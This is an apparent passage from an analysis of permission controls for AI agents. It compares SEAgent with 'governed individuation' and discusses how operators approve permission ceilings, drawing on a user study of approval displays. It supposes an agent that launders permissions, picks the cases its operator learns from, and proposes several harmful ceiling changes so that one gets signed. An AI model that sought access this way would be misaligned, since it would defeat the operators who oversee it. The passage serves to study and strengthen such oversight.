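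Both SEAgent and governed individuation keep the agent from editing the rules, but SEAgent's policies are easier to widen and allow more by default. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, whereas Qin and colleagues' guard refuses any effect that the ceiling doesn't include. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents don't seek extra access unless an outsider prompts them to, so they don't consider an agent that launders permissions for its own purposes.

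SEAgent can also learn from the user. When a policy requires it to ask, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception that takes priority in later decisions. The exception covers only the exact path the information took, so it generalises much less than the guard in the office did. But if the path records the tools and not the contents, an exception for mailing a floor plan could also cover the payroll sheet.

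### The operator is a learner too

A signature proves who approved a new ceiling, but the decision can still be wrong. Like the guard, the operator has to generalise from past cases, and the agent may have chosen them.

Suppose the office's ceiling covers four folders: Projects, Sales, Marketing and Visitors. Requests from the other two, Press and Staff, always go to the owner. The assistant asks to send twelve harmless files from Press, and the owner correctly approves them all. Tired of the interruptions, she signs a new ceiling that covers every folder. She needed to add only the 50 mailings from Press, but she has also added 50 from Staff. The guard never exceeded its ceiling, but the owner made the same mistake an unrestricted guard would have made.

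Qin and colleagues' theorems don't address this, because they treat any change the operator signs as authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an assistant that turns a person's single decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that better information would help operators, but not enough. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

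| What the display showed | Unsafe actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

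The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. If an operator made independent mistakes at that rate, an agent that proposed five harmful changes to the ceiling would have about a 75% chance of getting at least one signed. Operators might do better than unpaid volunteers, since they sign rarely and have more at stake.

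Automatic tightening could add to the pressure on the operator. In governed individuation, the system can lower its own ceiling without a signature but needs one to raise it back. If the system becomes too strict, as SED did after one planted episode, harmless work stops until the operator signs a higher ceiling. Under time pressure, the operator may sign one that is higher than the work requires.

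Changes to the ceiling are rare, so an operator has time to examine each one, unlike a guard that learns from every request. Before the owner signs, separate software could list everything the new ceiling would add, including actions that nobody has requested. In the office, the list would contain 50 mailings from Press and 50 from Staff, and she would probably notice the ones from Staff.
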